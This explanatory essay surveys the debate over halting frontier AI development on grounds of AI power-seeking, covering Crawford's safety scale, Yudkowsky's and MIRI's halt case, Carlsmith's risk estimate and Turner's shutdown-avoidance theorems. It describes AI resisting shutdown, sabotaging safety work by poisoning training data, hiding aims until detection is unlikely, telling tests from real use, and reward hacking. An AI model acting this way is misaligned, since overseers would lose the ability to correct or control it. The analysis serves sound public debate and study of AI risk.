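# Arguments for and against halting or slowing frontier AI development because AI systems might seek power

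## What does it mean to say that an AI system is too dangerous for anyone to use?

Frontier AI development means building the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day and their successors. Some researchers and campaigners want it to stop. One of their arguments is that a capable enough AI system with almost any goal would try to gain resources and resist shutdown, so nobody could use it safely, however careful they were. Critics reply that trained people use real systems for limited tasks, and that the theory behind the fear proves less than its defenders claim. Others, including senior staff at the companies that build these systems, want development to slow down or pause.

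Much of the quarrel depends on what "safe" means, and on a few technical terms.

### The basic terms

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, describes frontier AI as particularly capable general-purpose AI. "General-purpose" means that one system can do many kinds of work. For example, the models behind Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, can draft a letter, write computer code and explain chemistry, while a chess program can only play chess.

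An agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions towards a goal, for instance by running code or using the internet. A system that compares fares, fills in the form and buys a plane ticket is an agent, while a chatbot that only recommends a flight is not. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), the important difference from earlier generative AI is that agents act, directly affecting their surroundings and the systems they connect to.

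Misalignment means that a system's goals or behaviour differ from what its developers or users intended. A mild and common case is sycophancy, the tendency to flatter. A chatbot that tells a user his mistaken diagnosis is right is misaligned, though no one would call it dangerous in the way a weapon is. The word describes what a system tends to do with its abilities, so a weak system can be more misaligned than a strong one. In the safety report, Bengio and colleagues describe two ways misalignment can arise. Developers may give the system an objective that only roughly matches what they want, or the system may learn a goal that fits all its training examples but turns out to be wrong in a new situation.

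Reward hacking belongs with the first of these. Developers train many systems by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs they want and penalises outputs they don't. A system hacks the reward when it scores well without doing what the score was meant to measure. *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (2026) gives the example of a simulated robot arm that earned points whenever a camera showed an object in its grasping area. Such an arm can earn points by moving to where the object only looks grasped from the camera's angle.

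An AI system seeks power when it acquires or keeps resources, influence or freedom from interference beyond what its users intended. If a firm asked an agent to tidy its files, and the agent gave itself an administrator's password and kept it after the job was done, that would be power-seeking on a small scale. An agent that rents a server because its user told it to also gains a resource, but it isn't seeking power because it is following its instructions.

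People who argue for a halt on these grounds most fear a takeover, in which AI systems permanently deprive humanity of control over its future. A takeover need not kill everyone. Carlsmith writes of humanity "killed or disempowered" in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay he wrote in his own name while working at Anthropic. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes a process that could lead to a takeover. A company hands part of its AI research to a misaligned agent, the agent poisons the training data or undermines the safety work for the next system, and that system is misaligned too. This would become a takeover if it continued until nobody could correct or switch off the systems that ran the economy and the armed forces.

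"Loss of control" is a looser phrase that writers use in different ways. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* uses it for both temporary and permanent incidents, so it would include an agent that escaped supervision for a weekend. In the safety report, Bengio and colleagues reserve "loss of control scenario" for cases with no clear path to regaining control. They also describe a passive kind, in which people come to rely on AI so heavily for decisions that human control declines. The argument from power-seeking does not cover this kind, because it can happen without any system seeking power.

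Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. No such system exists. A claim may be true of superintelligence but false of the systems now on sale, and much confusion comes from failing to distinguish the two.

### Crawford's four levels

In *What does it mean for AI to be “safe”?* (June 2023), Jason Crawford, the founder of Roots of Progress, observed that people in the AI debate often talk past each other because they apply different standards of safety. He proposed a four-level scale meant to fit any technology. The table gives each level with the policy and examples he attached to it.

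| Level | How safe | Usual policy | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | So dangerous that no one can use it safely | A general ban | The most harmful drugs and chemicals; arguably the most dangerous pathogens and the most destructive weapons |
| 2 | Safe only in very careful use | Trained professionals only | Running a power plant; flying an airliner; prescribing drugs |
| 3 | Safe unless the user is reckless or malicious | Open to anyone, perhaps with a basic licence or permit | Driving a car; taking prescription drugs |
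| 4 | So safe that no one can cause serious harm with it | No special measures | Many household goods; anything a passenger may take on an aeroplane |

Crawford rates prescribing a drug as level 2 and taking the same drug as level 3. The ratings therefore apply more to activities, done by certain kinds of people under certain rules, than to objects.

The strongest "doom" position, in Crawford's account, puts AI at level 1: even the most carefully designed system would take over the world and kill everyone, so development should stop. If AI is at level 2, developing it is reasonably safe, but there is a case for leaving it to a few companies that offer access only through an online service. Crawford took this to be roughly the view of OpenAI and other leading companies in 2023. At level 3, the main danger is that a terrorist group or a mad scientist uses an AI to cause havoc, perhaps more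 than they intended. Level 4 would be welcome, but he doubted that anyone could reach it by changing the AI alone, because the whole world's security systems would need strengthening. He also noted that people who compare AI to a genie leave out levels 2 and 3, since they place a superintelligent system at either level 1 or level 4.

Crawford has argued against level 1, but the scale is useful whether or not he is right. It shows why two people can argue about whether AI is safe without making progress. One says that AI is safe because trained professionals know the pitfalls and can avoid them. The other says that it is dangerous because a malicious person could do great harm with it. If AI is at level 2 or 3, both statements are true.

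Putting AI at level 1 of the scale means claiming that no design, staff training or amount of supervision would make it safe to use. A long list of accidents does not establish this by itself, because each accident might be the fault of people who took too little care. Someone who puts AI at level 2 can also accept that careless users will cause disasters.

### What counts as safe

Crawford called the scheme oversimplified. He said there could be more than four levels, or a continuous spectrum, and that weapons are a special case because their makers design them to do harm. He also said that how tightly a society regulates something depends on both its value and its danger, so the table's policy column does not follow from its safety column alone. Three of his other caveats are more relevant to AI.

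He used "safe" to mean acceptably safe, not perfectly safe, and what is acceptable depends on how large the possible harm is. People accept some deaths on the roads, but a much smaller chance of failure could be unacceptable if the possible harm is a takeover. A system that had worked well a thousand times might still belong at level 1 if the next use carried even a modest risk of an irreversible catastrophe. So neither a good record nor a bad one settles whether a system belongs at level 1. The scale doesn't specify how small the chance of catastrophe would have to be.

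He also wrote that a technology's safety depends on the social system it is part of, including laws and culture. Flying an airliner is a level 2 activity because pilots train for years and regulators inspect the aircraft. Without these safeguards, the same aircraft would be far more dangerous. This caveat helps critics of a halt, since it suggests that better institutions could move AI up the scale. It also helps supporters of a halt, who can argue that AI isn't at level 2 yet if the institutions that would keep it there don't yet exist.

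Crawford's third point was that accidents and deliberate misuse may need separate scales. The fact that airports screen passengers for weapons, for example, is little evidence of how safe flying is when everyone means well. Power-seeking by an AI system fits awkwardly on either scale, because the user has not misused the system and need not have made a mistake like a pilot's. In the safety report, Bengio and colleagues classify loss of control as a malfunction, separate from malicious use, which is probably the closest fit. But most malfunctions do not involve plans, and much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether an AI's malfunctions would.

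### Halt, pause and slowdown

Crawford wrote that, under the doom position, AI development should be stopped or "paused" indefinitely. The two words mean the same thing when a ban has no end date. Other proposals differ considerably in how much they restrict and how they end.

A halt stops frontier development with no set end date and is lifted only when those who want to build have shown that it is safe to continue. They might do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use or training run. Carlsmith considers an indefinite shutdown of nearly all AI development the most extreme form of what he calls capability restraint. He doesn't think the AI safety community should turn almost wholly to campaigning for restraint, but he would still have companies make safety cases at least as detailed as those for nuclear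 power or commercial flight.

A pause is temporary and ends on a date or on an event. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models pauses that end on a date, in which a leading developer and its follower both stop for 24 or 36 months. As Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, the advantage of a date is that nobody can dispute whether it has arrived. But a date is a poor guide to risk, and developers who are confident that the agreement will lapse can spend the pause preparing to build faster afterwards.

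Pauses that end when a particular event occurs are usually triggered by an event too. Meta's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), committed the company to pause development if a model appeared to uniquely enable one of the threats on its list, while staff investigated what barriers remained. It used the stronger word "stop" for a model that reached the critical risk threshold and whose risks the company could not mitigate. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) examined how several developers could pause together when one of them found sufficiently dangerous capabilities in a model, and distinguished this from calls for a general moratorium, which did not depend on test results.

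A conditional pause can amount to a halt. If development may resume only after someone demonstrates that further development is safe, and nobody knows how to demonstrate this, the pause has no foreseeable end.

In a slowdown, which many people now call pacing, development continues at a deliberately limited rate. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, comparing a pause to stepping on the brakes and pacing to declining to fit a rocket engine to a car already doing 65 miles an hour. A legal cap on the computing power used to train a system is a form of pacing. Finke argues that even a cap below what companies commonly use would not pause development, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the systems.

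Asking for the means to slow AI development is different from asking for a slowdown. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that, according to Fortune (2026), asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. In early June, Anthropic had said that the world would benefit from having the option to "slow or temporarily pause" frontier development (Scientific American, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). Neither statement called for a halt. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, went further and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*).

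One company or many can do any of the three. Carlsmith distinguishes a developer that uses its lead over its rivals to do safety work, and so slows down without falling behind, from one that drops out of the race and accepts that it will fall behind. A cautious company can do either alone, but collective restraint needs a regulator, a treaty or some other arrangement between competitors.

### Using a system and building one

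Crawford's scale rates the use of technology that already exists, while a halt governs the building of technology that does not. This limit matters more for this debate than any he listed. Bans, professional qualifications and driving licences all restrict who may use something that has already been made. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* similarly distinguishes invention, the development of new AI methods, from adoption, the decision of a person or firm to use the technology. Crawford's levels cover only adoption, not the invention that a halt would restrict.

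Nobody can measure how dangerous an AI system is before it is trained, whereas regulators can test an airliner and count its accidents. The safety report by Bengio and colleagues says that even developers find it hard to predict which abilities a new model will have. Testing a finished model before release has also become harder, because models now more often distinguish tests from real use. Any danger level assigned to a future system is therefore a forecast, which one side bases on theory about what capable agents would do and the other on experience with existing agents.

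Building an AI system also involves using it, because its developers run it, test it and may put it to work long before any customer sees it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems, though no system yet designs and builds its own successor unaided. A level 2 policy that kept the public out and let professionals in would still allow this use. That is fine if AI is at level 2, but if the next system is at level 1, the professionals who build it are the first people in danger, and a ban that began at release would come too late.

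So a person can place every AI system now in use at level 2 or 3 and still favour a halt, because they expect the next systems to be more dangerous. Someone else can accept that a superintelligence would be at level 1 but oppose a halt today, because they expect the systems of the next few years to fall well short of superintelligence, or expect developers to see the danger in time to stop.

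## How does the argument run from power-seeking to a halt?

Someone can believe that a future AI system would try to take over and still not want a halt. They might prefer licences and inspections, or want a careful company to build a safe system before a careless one builds a dangerous one. To get from power-seeking to a halt, an advocate needs four premises:

- (A) A sufficiently capable AI system built with present methods would seek power to a catastrophic degree.
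- (B) No user, however careful, could prevent this.
- (C) Such a system may come soon, and its developers could not tell beforehand that they were building it.
- (D) A halt is feasible and better than the alternatives.

Premise A draws on the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals would pursue the same means, such as survival and resources. A robot told to fetch coffee can't do so if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. Money, computers and influence would help with almost any goal. Crawford (2023) rejects the extreme form of the argument but explains in a second essay on AI safety that it implies no goal is safe to give an advanced AI, and that people couldn't count on shutting the system down when it misbehaved. Theorists have tried to prove versions of the thesis but disagree about how much they have proved.

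The claim is also limited to AI "built with present methods". Very few people believe that every possible advanced AI would seek power, since that would make the problem unsolvable. Most advocates of a halt think that a solution exists but that nobody has found it, so they ask for a halt rather than a permanent ban.

Premise B puts the system at level 1 of Crawford's scale. Without premise B, society could leave advanced AI to trained professionals. Premise C explains why developers can't carry on until they see the danger and then stop. Premise D is needed because a halt would not be worth having if nobody could enforce it or if it left the world in more danger than before.

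### How the main defenders support the premises

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), brought the argument to a wide audience in March 2023 with an article in TIME. An open letter had just asked all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Yudkowsky thought this was better than nothing, but he didn't sign because he thought the letter asked for far too little. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the case at length in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That November, a team at MIRI published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains a draft treaty to bring about a halt and the team's reasons for it.

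In his version of premise A, Yudkowsky expects the AI to be indifferent to people rather than to hate them. He wrote in TIME that someone could in principle make an AI that cared about human beings, but nobody knows how, and an AI that didn't care would treat people as a source of atoms it could use for something else. He added that the danger comes from any powerful system that searches hard for ways to bring about a complicated result, whether or not the system is conscious.

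Scher and colleagues expect present methods to produce such a system, partly because of how modern AI is trained. An automated process adjusts hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers, called weights, and the AI's behaviour emerges from them rather than from code that engineers write line by line. Researchers can sometimes find features in the weights that go with particular inputs or outputs, but nobody can set the weights by hand to give the system a chosen goal, or predict with confidence how it will act in situations unlike its training. Meanwhile, the systems are getting better at long tasks, and so at pursuing goals. The paper also argues that developers have failed at easier problems, since they have tried and failed to stop their models from reward hacking, lying to users and giving way to jailbreaks (inputs crafted to get round a model's safeguards).

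This is good evidence that developers can't guarantee what an advanced system would want. Premise A requires more, because a system with slightly wrong goals might be a nuisance without trying to take over. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they do not fully defend their view that developers will fail to solve alignment in time. They offer "general intuitions" for thinking that success is far from guaranteed. That is a much weaker claim than the one in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, but they think it is enough to justify a halt.

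Yudkowsky gives two arguments for premise B. The first is that people would lose any contest with a hostile superintelligence, just as a ten-year-old would lose at chess to Stockfish 15, a program far stronger than any human player. The second is that keeping the system inside a computer would not help. Some laboratories make proteins to order from DNA sequences sent by email, so he thinks an AI with only an internet connection could start building things in the physical world. Stockfish plays against the child because its makers designed it to win games, so the chess comparison shows who would win a contest but not why one would happen. Only premise A gives a reason to expect a contest between people and a superintelligence.

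His second argument is that nobody would get a second try. Engineers usually make a technology safe by learning from failures, but after a failure with a superintelligence there would be no one left to learn. Users also need past failures to know how to be careful. Pilots, for example, know which precautions to take because investigators have studied earlier crashes and changed the procedures. In comments on a draft of Crawford's essay, Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether trained professionals would know what to do if they couldn't learn by making mistakes that did little harm. He believed that if developers scaled up current methods to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at a human level across all intellectual work, "even the most cautious user would fail".

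Mowshowitz also thought that Crawford was asking the wrong question. Even if someone could use a superintelligent system safely, they would still have to know how, accept a large loss of performance for safety despite pressure from rivals, and make sure that nobody else took the riskier course. An advocate of a halt can therefore replace premise B with the weaker premise that someone would fail to take enough care. This premise is easier to believe, but it gives less support for a halt. If careful people can use the technology safely, governments could try to restrict it to them, so a halt becomes one option among several.

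Premise C holds that superintelligence might be close and that developers can't tell how close it is. In 2023 Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that the important thresholds might not be obvious, and that a laboratory could cross one without noticing. Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous abilities. They also fear a feedback loop in which AI systems take over AI research and, within months or a few years, produce systems far beyond human ability. Some of the independent experts they cite gave median dates between 2028 and 2033 for when this research will be automated. The argument for stopping now needs both parts of the premise. If superintelligence were a century away, there would be little reason to stop now, even if thresholds were hard to see. If it were close but developers could measure how close, they could continue until they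 were near it.

The field needed more than sixty years to get from the first proposals of artificial intelligence to the systems of 2023. Yudkowsky also argued that making superintelligence safe, by which he meant only that it would not kill literally everyone, could take at least half as long. This is why he rejected a six-month pause.

The defenders differ more on premise D than on the others. In the TIME article, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. If a country outside the agreement built a prohibited data centre, he wanted states to destroy it by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. He later explained that he meant the risk that the other country would retaliate, and was not proposing that anyone use nuclear weapons first. He wrote that he didn't expect anyone to adopt the policy, though he thought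 a coalition of nuclear powers could carry it out if enough people decided they did not want to die.

The later works are more hopeful. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, quotes Yudkowsky and Soares as writing that the situation isn't hopeless, because superintelligence does not exist yet and people can still prevent it. Scher and colleagues point out that frontier development needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors could track. But they think a halt has to cover every country. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone, and that others would probably catch up in a couple of years if only the United States and China stopped.

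They admit that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist, and they list its drawbacks: lost benefits from AI, losses to industry and financial markets, the end of America's technological lead, leaks of sensitive information during inspections, and some new opportunities for authoritarian government. They accept these drawbacks because they think racing towards superintelligence is worse. Based on premise B, they reject strict regulation and licensing because regulators don't know how to align an advanced AI either, so they would have no safe design to require.

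### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021) shared much of this fear but put the risk far lower. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written while he worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, he broke the worry into six premises and gave each a probability.

His argument concerns what he calls APS systems, which have advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans using a model of the world that is good enough to represent the effects of gaining power over people. An APS system need not be a superintelligence, since it could be far better than any human at engineering and worse at many other things.

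The table gives his premises, all of which concern the period up to 2070, with his probabilities from 2021.

| Premise | Probability, if the earlier premises are true |
|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
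| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways with a high impact, say more than $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

Because each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, multiplying them gives the chance that all six are:

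0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Carlsmith put the risk of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5 per cent. He called the estimate highly unstable and asked readers to treat the numbers as tentative. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 per cent.

The product depends heavily on premises 1 and 2, which do not concern whether the systems are dangerous. A reader who became certain of both and kept Carlsmith's other estimates would put the product at about 10 per cent. His 2021 figures for the later premises imply that even after power-seeking systems had done a trillion dollars of damage, there would be only a 38 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe. He thought it plausible that people would contain a series of worsening failures, and that the failures would lead to recalls, laws, international agreements or bans. He noted that accidents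 had helped turn some countries away from nuclear power, and that people had largely chosen not to clone human beings.

Carlsmith also saw ways this correction could fail. Capabilities might grow too fast for anyone to learn from the failures. Safer systems might cost more or do less, which would put cautious developers at a disadvantage. And a misaligned system with long-term goals might behave well for a long time after its release, because open power-seeking would not yet be worth the risk of detection. This last possibility is close to the second half of premise C, but Carlsmith offered it as one way to fail, not as something to expect of every advanced system.

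His argument differs from the case for a halt in other ways. His third premise is that building a safe system is much harder than building a dangerous one that looks good enough to sell, whereas premise A is that present methods would lead to disaster. His fourth requires only that some deployed systems seek power. A catastrophe could follow from these premises even if careful developers never caused any trouble, so the premises do not put AI at level 1. He also offered nothing like premise D, because he deliberately did not address what people should do about the risk.

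### Near-certain death and a risk of one in ten

Carlsmith's six premises are hard to turn into near-certainty. If each had a probability of 90 per cent, the product would be only 53 per cent. For a product of 95 per cent, they would have to average more than 99 per cent. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because the result depends partly on how one divides up the story. Any forecast will get a low probability if someone splits it into enough steps and doubts each one a little. Carlsmith added an appendix on how arguments with many steps can mislead. Yudkowsky treats everyone's death as the normal result of building a superintelligence under present conditions, so he thinks survival, rather than catastrophe, requires a long list of things to go right.

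The gap between the two estimates also matters for policy. If building a superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, its benefits hardly count, because nobody would live to enjoy them. In that case, no country would gain by building it first, and a halt might be worth attempting even if it would probably fail.

If the risk of takeover is 10 per cent, the benefits of AI count, because nine times out of ten there would be no takeover and a halt would have delayed those benefits. An advocate of a halt then has to show how much of the risk it would remove and whether a less drastic measure would do nearly as well. Suppose, to invent some figures, that strict testing would halve the 10 per cent risk, while a halt would cut it to 2 per cent. The halt is safer, but only by three percentage points, and it has greater drawbacks. If the risk began at 95 per cent, testing that halved it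 would still leave humanity with almost an even chance of destruction, which few people would accept.

Scher and colleagues reply that a 10 per cent chance of extinction is already unacceptable. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had spoken of a 20 per cent probability of catastrophe, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of a 10 to 25 per cent chance that something would go catastrophically wrong for civilisation. These figures do not all measure the same thing, since a catastrophe could fall short of extinction, and extinction could have a cause other than an AI that sought power. But they show that some people who build AI, or know it best, think the danger is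 far from negligible.

The paper then compares AI with nuclear power, where societies take strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. The comparison is a strong argument for strict precautions but a weaker one for a halt, because countries that impose strict rules on nuclear power still build and run reactors. They can do so because engineers know how to run a reactor safely and inspectors know what to check. Extending the argument to a halt requires the paper's claim that nobody has equivalent knowledge about advanced AI. The case for a halt therefore depends on premise B, or something close to it, even though it doesn't require near-certain doom.

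### Which systems could no one use safely?

Crawford described the extreme view as the claim that "no one today can use it safely", at least until researchers discover new ways to align an AI's goals. When he posted the essay on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk, a commenter objected to the word "today". The commenter wrote that nearly everyone agrees the worry about extinction concerns future AI. Crawford's wording could refer to the systems people use now, the ones that will soon replace them, or superintelligence.

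No prominent author appears to claim that today's systems are unsafe to use. Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that the key issue was what happens once AI becomes smarter than people. The central claim of his book with Soares, as quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, is about superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques". Scher and colleagues call current applications safe and want people to keep them. They do say that if agents trained with present methods had the capacity to disempower humanity, nobody could trust them not to.

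So the fact that millions of people use chatbots without harm doesn't refute the case for a halt. A chatbot's lying or cheating on a test may be evidence of how training affects a system's goals, but it doesn't put that chatbot at level 1. Crawford disputed the word "today", rating AI at level 2 or 3, but he also doubted that every sufficiently advanced system would seek power.

The defenders say less, and with less confidence, about the systems that will come next. In 2023 Yudkowsky argued against building GPT-5, but for a different reason. He wrote that if it improved on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 had on GPT-3, nobody could still say it was probably not self-aware, and that people who don't know what they are making should stop. Scher and colleagues want the halt to begin before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research. They think such a system would carry serious risks of its own,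 but they mainly fear it would speed up the arrival of superintelligence. Mowshowitz goes further and expects even a careful user to fail with an AGI built by current methods. Carlsmith's APS systems might also arrive before superintelligence, but he gave them a modest chance of causing a catastrophe and did not claim that careful people couldn't use them.

Yudkowsky and Soares make the level 1 claim without reservation only about superintelligence built with roughly today's methods and understanding. So an advocate of a halt who accepts that today's systems are safe to use and isn't sure about the next ones needs premise C to explain why development should stop now.

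## Has it been shown that AI systems with harmless goals would seek power?

Premise A is a prediction of catastrophic power-seeking by AI systems that don't exist yet, so nobody can test it directly. Its defenders therefore argue from theory, and some theorists have tried to prove parts of it mathematically.

### The coffee-fetching robot

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee. Even if nobody programs it to fear death, the robot has a reason to stay on, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) names Omohundro (2008) and Bostrom (2012) as the most prominent advocates of the wider thesis of instrumental convergence.

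Their lists include other means besides survival. An agent would usually want to keep its present goal. A coffee robot, for example, would fetch less coffee if someone reprogrammed it to make tea. An agent would also want information and resources. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, imagine an AI system with the harmless goal of proving mathematical theorems. It could use a great deal of money to hire research assistants or to pay for computers that search for proofs.

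Bostrom called a means convergent if it would raise an agent's chance of achieving its goal across a wide range of goals and situations, and he inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue such means. He also defended the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Without that thesis, one could hope that a very intelligent robot would realise that making coffee doesn't justify seizing power.

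The argument gives the robot a reason to avoid the off switch, other things being equal. If the robot also cares about obeying its owner, it has a reason to let its owner switch it off, and the argument doesn't settle which reason is stronger. Bales and colleagues also note exceptions, such as the goal of doing nothing. Making the idea precise required defining "a wide range of goals" and finding a way to count them.

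### Turner's theorem

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) developed the first formal theory of what optimal agents tend to do. They used a Markov decision process, a standard model in reinforcement learning. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions available in each state, and the chance that an action leads to each possible next state. A reward function gives each state a number for how much the agent's goal favours it. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns the most reward over time. The discount rate γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, so an agent with a γ close to 1 is very patient.

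Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. The power of a state s is:

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for being in s, and V(s) is the highest total reward an agent can earn starting from s, with later rewards discounted. The average covers many possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that. The factor (1 − γ)/γ stops the figure from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

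Suppose a robot can either shut down forever or stay on. If it stays on, it can move to any one of three other end states, A, B or C, and remain there forever. Give each of the four end states a random reward between 0 and 1. A robot that shuts down gets the reward for shutdown, which averages 1/2. A robot that stays on can pick the best of three rewards, which averages 3/4. These averages are the robot's power in each case.

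Four different rewards, say 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. A patient robot heads for whichever state has the 4. That state is shutdown in 6 of the 24 arrangements, so the robot switches itself off in those and stays on in the other 18. Staying on is therefore optimal in three cases out of four, although nobody gave the robot a desire to survive.

The general proof works by swapping rewards. In any arrangement where shutdown is best, exchanging its reward with A's makes A best, so the robot should stay on. Each arrangement that favours shutdown is therefore matched by a different one that favours staying on, and shutdown can't be best in more than half of them. This holds for any starting set of rewards. By "most", Turner and colleagues mean that at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour one action as favour the other, so their 2021 theorem guarantees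 only that staying on is best in at least half. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, raised the guarantee to three-quarters for an environment with one shutdown state and three others, as in the example. They suggest that in the video game Pac-Man, where a surviving player can reach a huge number of outcomes, perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it optimal to die at once.

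The tendency to seek power doesn't follow simply from how Turner and colleagues define power. They give an example in which one move leads to more power than another (3/4 against 2/3) but is optimal for only a third of randomly drawn goals, because it is a detour for the rest. The tendency is more reliable when taking one path permanently rules out the other, as when someone switches a robot off.

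The result also depends on how much the robot cares about later rewards. Suppose the robot's first moment of staying on had its own random reward, and the robot cared about nothing after that moment. It would then compare that reward with the random reward for shutting down, and would choose shutdown half the time.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their theorem covers optimal policies in a finite world that the agent can fully observe, while trained systems rarely act optimally and often can't see everything that matters. They only conjecture that patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also say that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

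### Thorstad's ladder

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts the mathematics but denies that it supports the fear of takeover. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims, each stronger than the one before:

- Goal Realization: certain means would help agents achieve their goals, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those means.
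- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power.

Premise A requires something close to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, but the coffee example supports only Goal Realization. Thorstad uses himself to illustrate the difference. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, and he pursues it to some degree because he wants his monthly pay. But he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Very few people want to rule the world, and he thinks this is partly because most people find the prospect unappealing.

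*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) applies the same reasoning to survival. Staying switched on may serve one of an agent's goals but conflict with others, such as respecting what people want. Nobody can predict the agent's choice without knowing what else it values and how much.

Defenders usually try to fill this gap in the argument by appealing to misalignment. Russell imagined a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours, because that is the fastest way to run medical trials. Real systems have made smaller mistakes of this kind. For example, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it also learned to collect keys for their own sake. Where there were plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

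Thorstad agrees that such mistakes happen but sees no evidence that they would grow large enough to be dangerous. A system that slightly overvalued green tea would be misaligned but not a threat to anyone. He also put the cancer case to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which replied that it would not infect people because its aim would be to save lives and reduce suffering. The test is weak because a model can give the right answer to a hypothetical question and still act differently when it has power, and a system planning a takeover would have good reason to give the same answer. But GPT-4o's answer does count against the idea that an advanced AI would take "cure cancer" literally because it didn't understand what else people wanted.

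### Three objections to the theorem

Thorstad calls his first objection to Turner's theorem premise shifting. The theorem concerns whether an agent would avoid shutdown. In the argument that AI would take over, shutdown avoidance usually explains why people couldn't just switch off an AI that was trying to disempower them. It doesn't explain why the AI would try to disempower them. Turner's definition of power doesn't explain this either, since an agent has more power in his sense whenever it is better placed to achieve its goals, and those goals might be to help humanity or save the whales.

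Defenders of the argument can answer part of this objection. If an agent could be sure of staying on only by disempowering people, its wish to stay on would be enough to explain the attempt, without a separate desire for domination. Thorstad grants that the argument would work in that case. But an agent that resists one shutdown might only delay it or copy itself to another computer. To show that the agent would attempt a takeover, defenders must show that lesser steps would not be enough and that it cared enough about survival to go that far.

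The next objection concerns what Thorstad calls threat durability, the idea that a threat isn't serious if people can easily fix it. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave. Inside, the agent can move from any state to any other, but it only carries out harmless internal processes such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it offers more options than the outside world, so by Turner's reasoning most reward functions would favour going in.

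For example, suppose that m harmless end states replace shutdown in the earlier robot example, while A, B and C remain, and that different rewards are again distributed at random. The best reward is equally likely to fall on any state, so the robot stays in the outside world in 3/(m + 3) of the cases.

| Harmless end states | Share of cases in which A, B or C is best |
|---|---|
| 1 (shutdown only) | 75% |
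| 3 | 50% |
| 9 | 25% |
| 97 | 3% |

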